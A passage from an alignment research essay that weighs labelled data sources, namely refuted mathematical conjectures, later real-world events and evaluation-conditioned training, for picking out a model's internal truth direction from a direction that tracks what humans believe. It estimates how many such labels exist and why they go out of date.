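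Researchers could collect thousands of labels for facts that a reader may get wrong from the text, such as whether a man wrote a blog post or whether a loan applicant later defaulted. Such labels rule out a direction that, much like a human simulator, tracks what a reader would conclude from the text. The blog labels don't rule out a direction for what a fully informed person would say, because the bloggers knew the answer. The direction that best fits the blog labels might also track writing style instead of whether the claim that a man wrote the post is true.

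Events after the model's training cutoff give labels that no text in its training data could contain. The outcome of an election or a drug trial shows whether informed people's expectations were right. Someone willing to wait could collect hundreds of these labels.

But the model doesn't know the outcome of a future event either, so the labels support its truth direction only if it forecasts better than people do. Suppose the model is right on 65% of questions and informed people on 60%, and they disagree on a fifth of them. The model is then right on only 62.5% of the contested questions, and choosing its direction takes about 96 labels on contested questions, or about 480 on random ones. If both forecast equally well, no number of labels is enough to choose it. Experiments may be more promising than elections, because a model could infer a result from published findings that nobody has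 combined. But a direction chosen on forecasts might track how likely a claim sounds rather than whether it is true.

### Conjectures that experts believed

In mathematics, experts are sometimes wrong about a question for decades, and the correction comes with a proof that others can check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, as it does for a suitable square grid. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

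The announcement describes Erdős's view as the "prevailing belief", and *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, supports that description. Noga Alon calls it the common belief, and Timothy Gowers recalls that he never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom notes that Erdős believed it consistently, although the $500 prize he offered covered a disproof too. According to Scientific American, experts had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into disproving it. They also had evidence for it, since mathematicians had shown that it holds in some sense for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

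These recollections date from after the disproof, so people may misremember how sure they were. For two assumptions in computer science, there is a statement from before they were disproved. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Researchers assumed that no algorithm could solve them in far fewer than n² and n³ steps, respectively, and relied on this to argue that many other problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with algorithms that take about n¹·⁹⁹⁹² and n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵ steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the key algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

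Two years earlier, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch had called both assumptions "widely believed" in a draft blog post, which he later published on Computational Complexity as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He used the same words for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-no variables, takes a number of steps exponential in n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that hypothesis too, again with a proof in Lean. But Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that a related group of conjectures was false, and had told students so.

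The Jacobian conjecture is the easiest case to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that a brief calculation confirms it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same point, so nothing can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian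 Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Experts were less sure of the Jacobian conjecture than of the others. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that well-known mathematicians had claimed proofs that turned out to contain errors, so some evidently expected it to be true. But between 1997 and 2011 three specialists separately suggested that it might hold in two dimensions and fail in higher ones. If a model represents experts as divided, its human-belief direction gives the conjecture a probability near 0.5, so the label is only weak evidence against that direction. The label on the unit distance conjecture contradicts a much firmer belief, but checking the proof behind that label requires knowledge of algebraic number theory.

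### What the model has to know already

A refuted conjecture helps separate the truth direction from the human-belief direction only if the model represents the conjecture as false and also represents that people believe it. A model trained before the refutation has probably inherited the belief instead. A couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had thought of the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that mathematicians were divided. This reply gives no sign that the model represented the conjecture as false, though a probe could show something different.

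After seeing the 3SUM result, Vassilevska Williams ran a more informative test, asking two publicly available Claude models to refute the related conjectures she had doubted. Given only the earlier published papers, each model failed in three attempts. When she added a student's notes on their unfinished approach, each succeeded in under half an hour. After a further prompt, both models concluded that the 3SUM and APSP assumptions were false, but expressed doubt because the conclusion was so surprising. The models could work out the truth with help, but they probably did not already represent it. A probe that read their activations at the end of "3SUM takes about n² steps" would most likely have classified that statement as true, in line with the accepted view.

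A researcher could put the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in the prompt. A capable model can check it by calculation, so its truth direction should then mark the conjecture as false. A direction for what mathematicians generally believe should give the same result as before, so the label would rule it out. But a person who read the prompt would also conclude that the conjecture is false, so the label cannot separate the truth direction from a direction for what the reader would conclude.

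### Why these labels expire

Once a correction is public, experts change their minds, and later models are trained on the new view. Truth and expert belief then agree again, so the label no longer distinguishes them. It still does for a model whose training data ended before the correction. All the cases above could work for a model with data up to April 2026, but none could for a model with data up to November 2026.

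Developers could try to keep a label usable by removing every mention of the correction from the training data. That would be difficult for the 3SUM result, because many later papers on other problems will use the new algorithm or drop the old assumption without discussing the refutation. Developers could also use a refutation before publishing it. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture before the company asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Between those two events, nearly all experts still believed the conjecture, and researchers with access could have probed the model that found the disproof.

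Training a model only on old text would supply many labels, since science has overturned hundreds of beliefs that were common in 1900. But the model would mostly have read people who held those beliefs, so its truth direction would usually classify them as true. The labels would help identify the truth direction only where the old text contained enough evidence for the model to reach a better answer than the authors did.

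### From mathematics to claims about the world

A direction chosen using labeled conjectures must also classify other kinds of claim correctly, such as whether a proposed plan is dangerous. Some directions work in only one domain, so a direction that tracks only mathematical truth could match every conjecture's label and be useless elsewhere.

Each refutation described above showed that something surprising exists, whether a map, an arrangement of points or a fast algorithm. A direction that favors claims of existence would therefore match all of these labels. Researchers can rule it out by adding conjectures that experts believed and that turned out to be true. Gasarch mentions one, the Unique Games Conjecture, another of the hardness assumptions he favored. These added labels can't separate truth from expert belief, but they do eliminate directions that always favor the surprising answer.

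Refuted beliefs in medicine or physics would be closer to the claims that matter in practice, but they are harder to check. Anyone who knows some algebra can test Alpöge's map, but accepting that a drug doesn't work means trusting the people who ran the trial.

### Feedback of graded quality

Evaluation-conditioned training, the method of Harris and colleagues, does not need labels better than expert belief. As in their experiment on one-digit sums, each training prompt describes who is giving the feedback. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training prompts.

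The task with sums was easier than separating truth from human belief. Its training prompts stated the evaluator's leniency as a level between 33% and 100%. Below 67%, which covers half of that range, the model got more reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it. Much of the feedback therefore favored the truth, and the stated level distinguished it from the rest. But if everyone is wrong about a statement, feedback doesn't favor the truth at any level.

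Their other experiment is closer to the hard case, because none of its training answers were neutral. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. When the prompt then asked for an unbiased perspective, the model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of paired questions. The score was 49.8% when training prompts named no slant and 49.4% when they named one at random. The original model scored 82.0%, so the method undid a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted training. A Claude model graded the answers, and a related model had written the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

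Neutrality lies between the slants in the training data, so the model could reach it by averaging them, but the truth about a question that all experts get wrong lies outside the range of human feedback. Suppose that researchers collected labels from children, ordinary adults and experts, told the model who supplied each one, and then asked it for the labels that someone who is never wrong would give. The model might give the answers it represents as true, or those of an unusually good expert.

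Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that the model may learn how real evaluators behave and ignore a description of an ideal one. They expect the model to take the description seriously to some extent, but they are uncertain. They accept that the descriptions will have errors, but argue that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving perfect feedback.

### How many labels there are

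| Source | Labels available for one model | Belief that the labels can contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | hundreds | popular belief |
| Professional exams | thousands | the labelers' belief |
| Records that judges don't see | thousands | what a reader would conclude |
| Later events | perhaps hundreds a year | what informed people expected |
| Refuted conjectures | about five independent ones from May to October 2026 | expert belief when the training data ended |

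The last row counts the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the joint refutation of the 3SUM and APSP assumptions, and the sum-product conjecture in number theory. A June post in Computational Complexity (2026) lists widespread belief in the sum-product conjecture as one obstacle to solving it, so the conjecture was evidently false. A systematic search would find more cases, particularly less famous ones.

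A single refutation can correct many beliefs. Gasarch estimates that 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM and another 15 to 20 to APSP, so the new algorithm shows that 30 to 40 problems are easier than experts thought. One of them is measuring how much two tree diagrams differ. But these beliefs were all true or all false together, so a direction that is right about one will tend to be right about the rest. Together they are therefore little more useful than one label for choosing between truth and expert belief.

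If the truth direction is never wrong, one contested label is enough to distinguish it from the human-belief direction. If it is right on 75% of contested statements, as in the earlier example, five independent labels give a 90% chance that it matches more of them than the human-belief direction does, and nine give a 95% chance. The earlier figure of 24 labels came from a looser bound.

Few refuted conjectures will be contested, however, because the model must represent the truth about them before anyone tells it. Suppose that experts abandon ten independent beliefs a year, that researchers choose a direction one year after the training data end, and that the model represents the truth about one belief in ten. Only one label is then contested, because both directions give the wrong answer on the other nine beliefs. Getting nine contested labels would take about 90 refutations a year if the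 model still represented the truth about one in ten, or a model that already represented the truth about nine of the original ten.

AI systems may soon refute conjectures that quickly, and a model that finds refutations itself is more likely to represent them as true. Mathematics could therefore supply tens of labels that contradict expert belief, but it is unlikely to supply hundreds for any one model before the corrections reach its successor. Later events could supply hundreds of labels about the world if the model forecasts those events better than people do.
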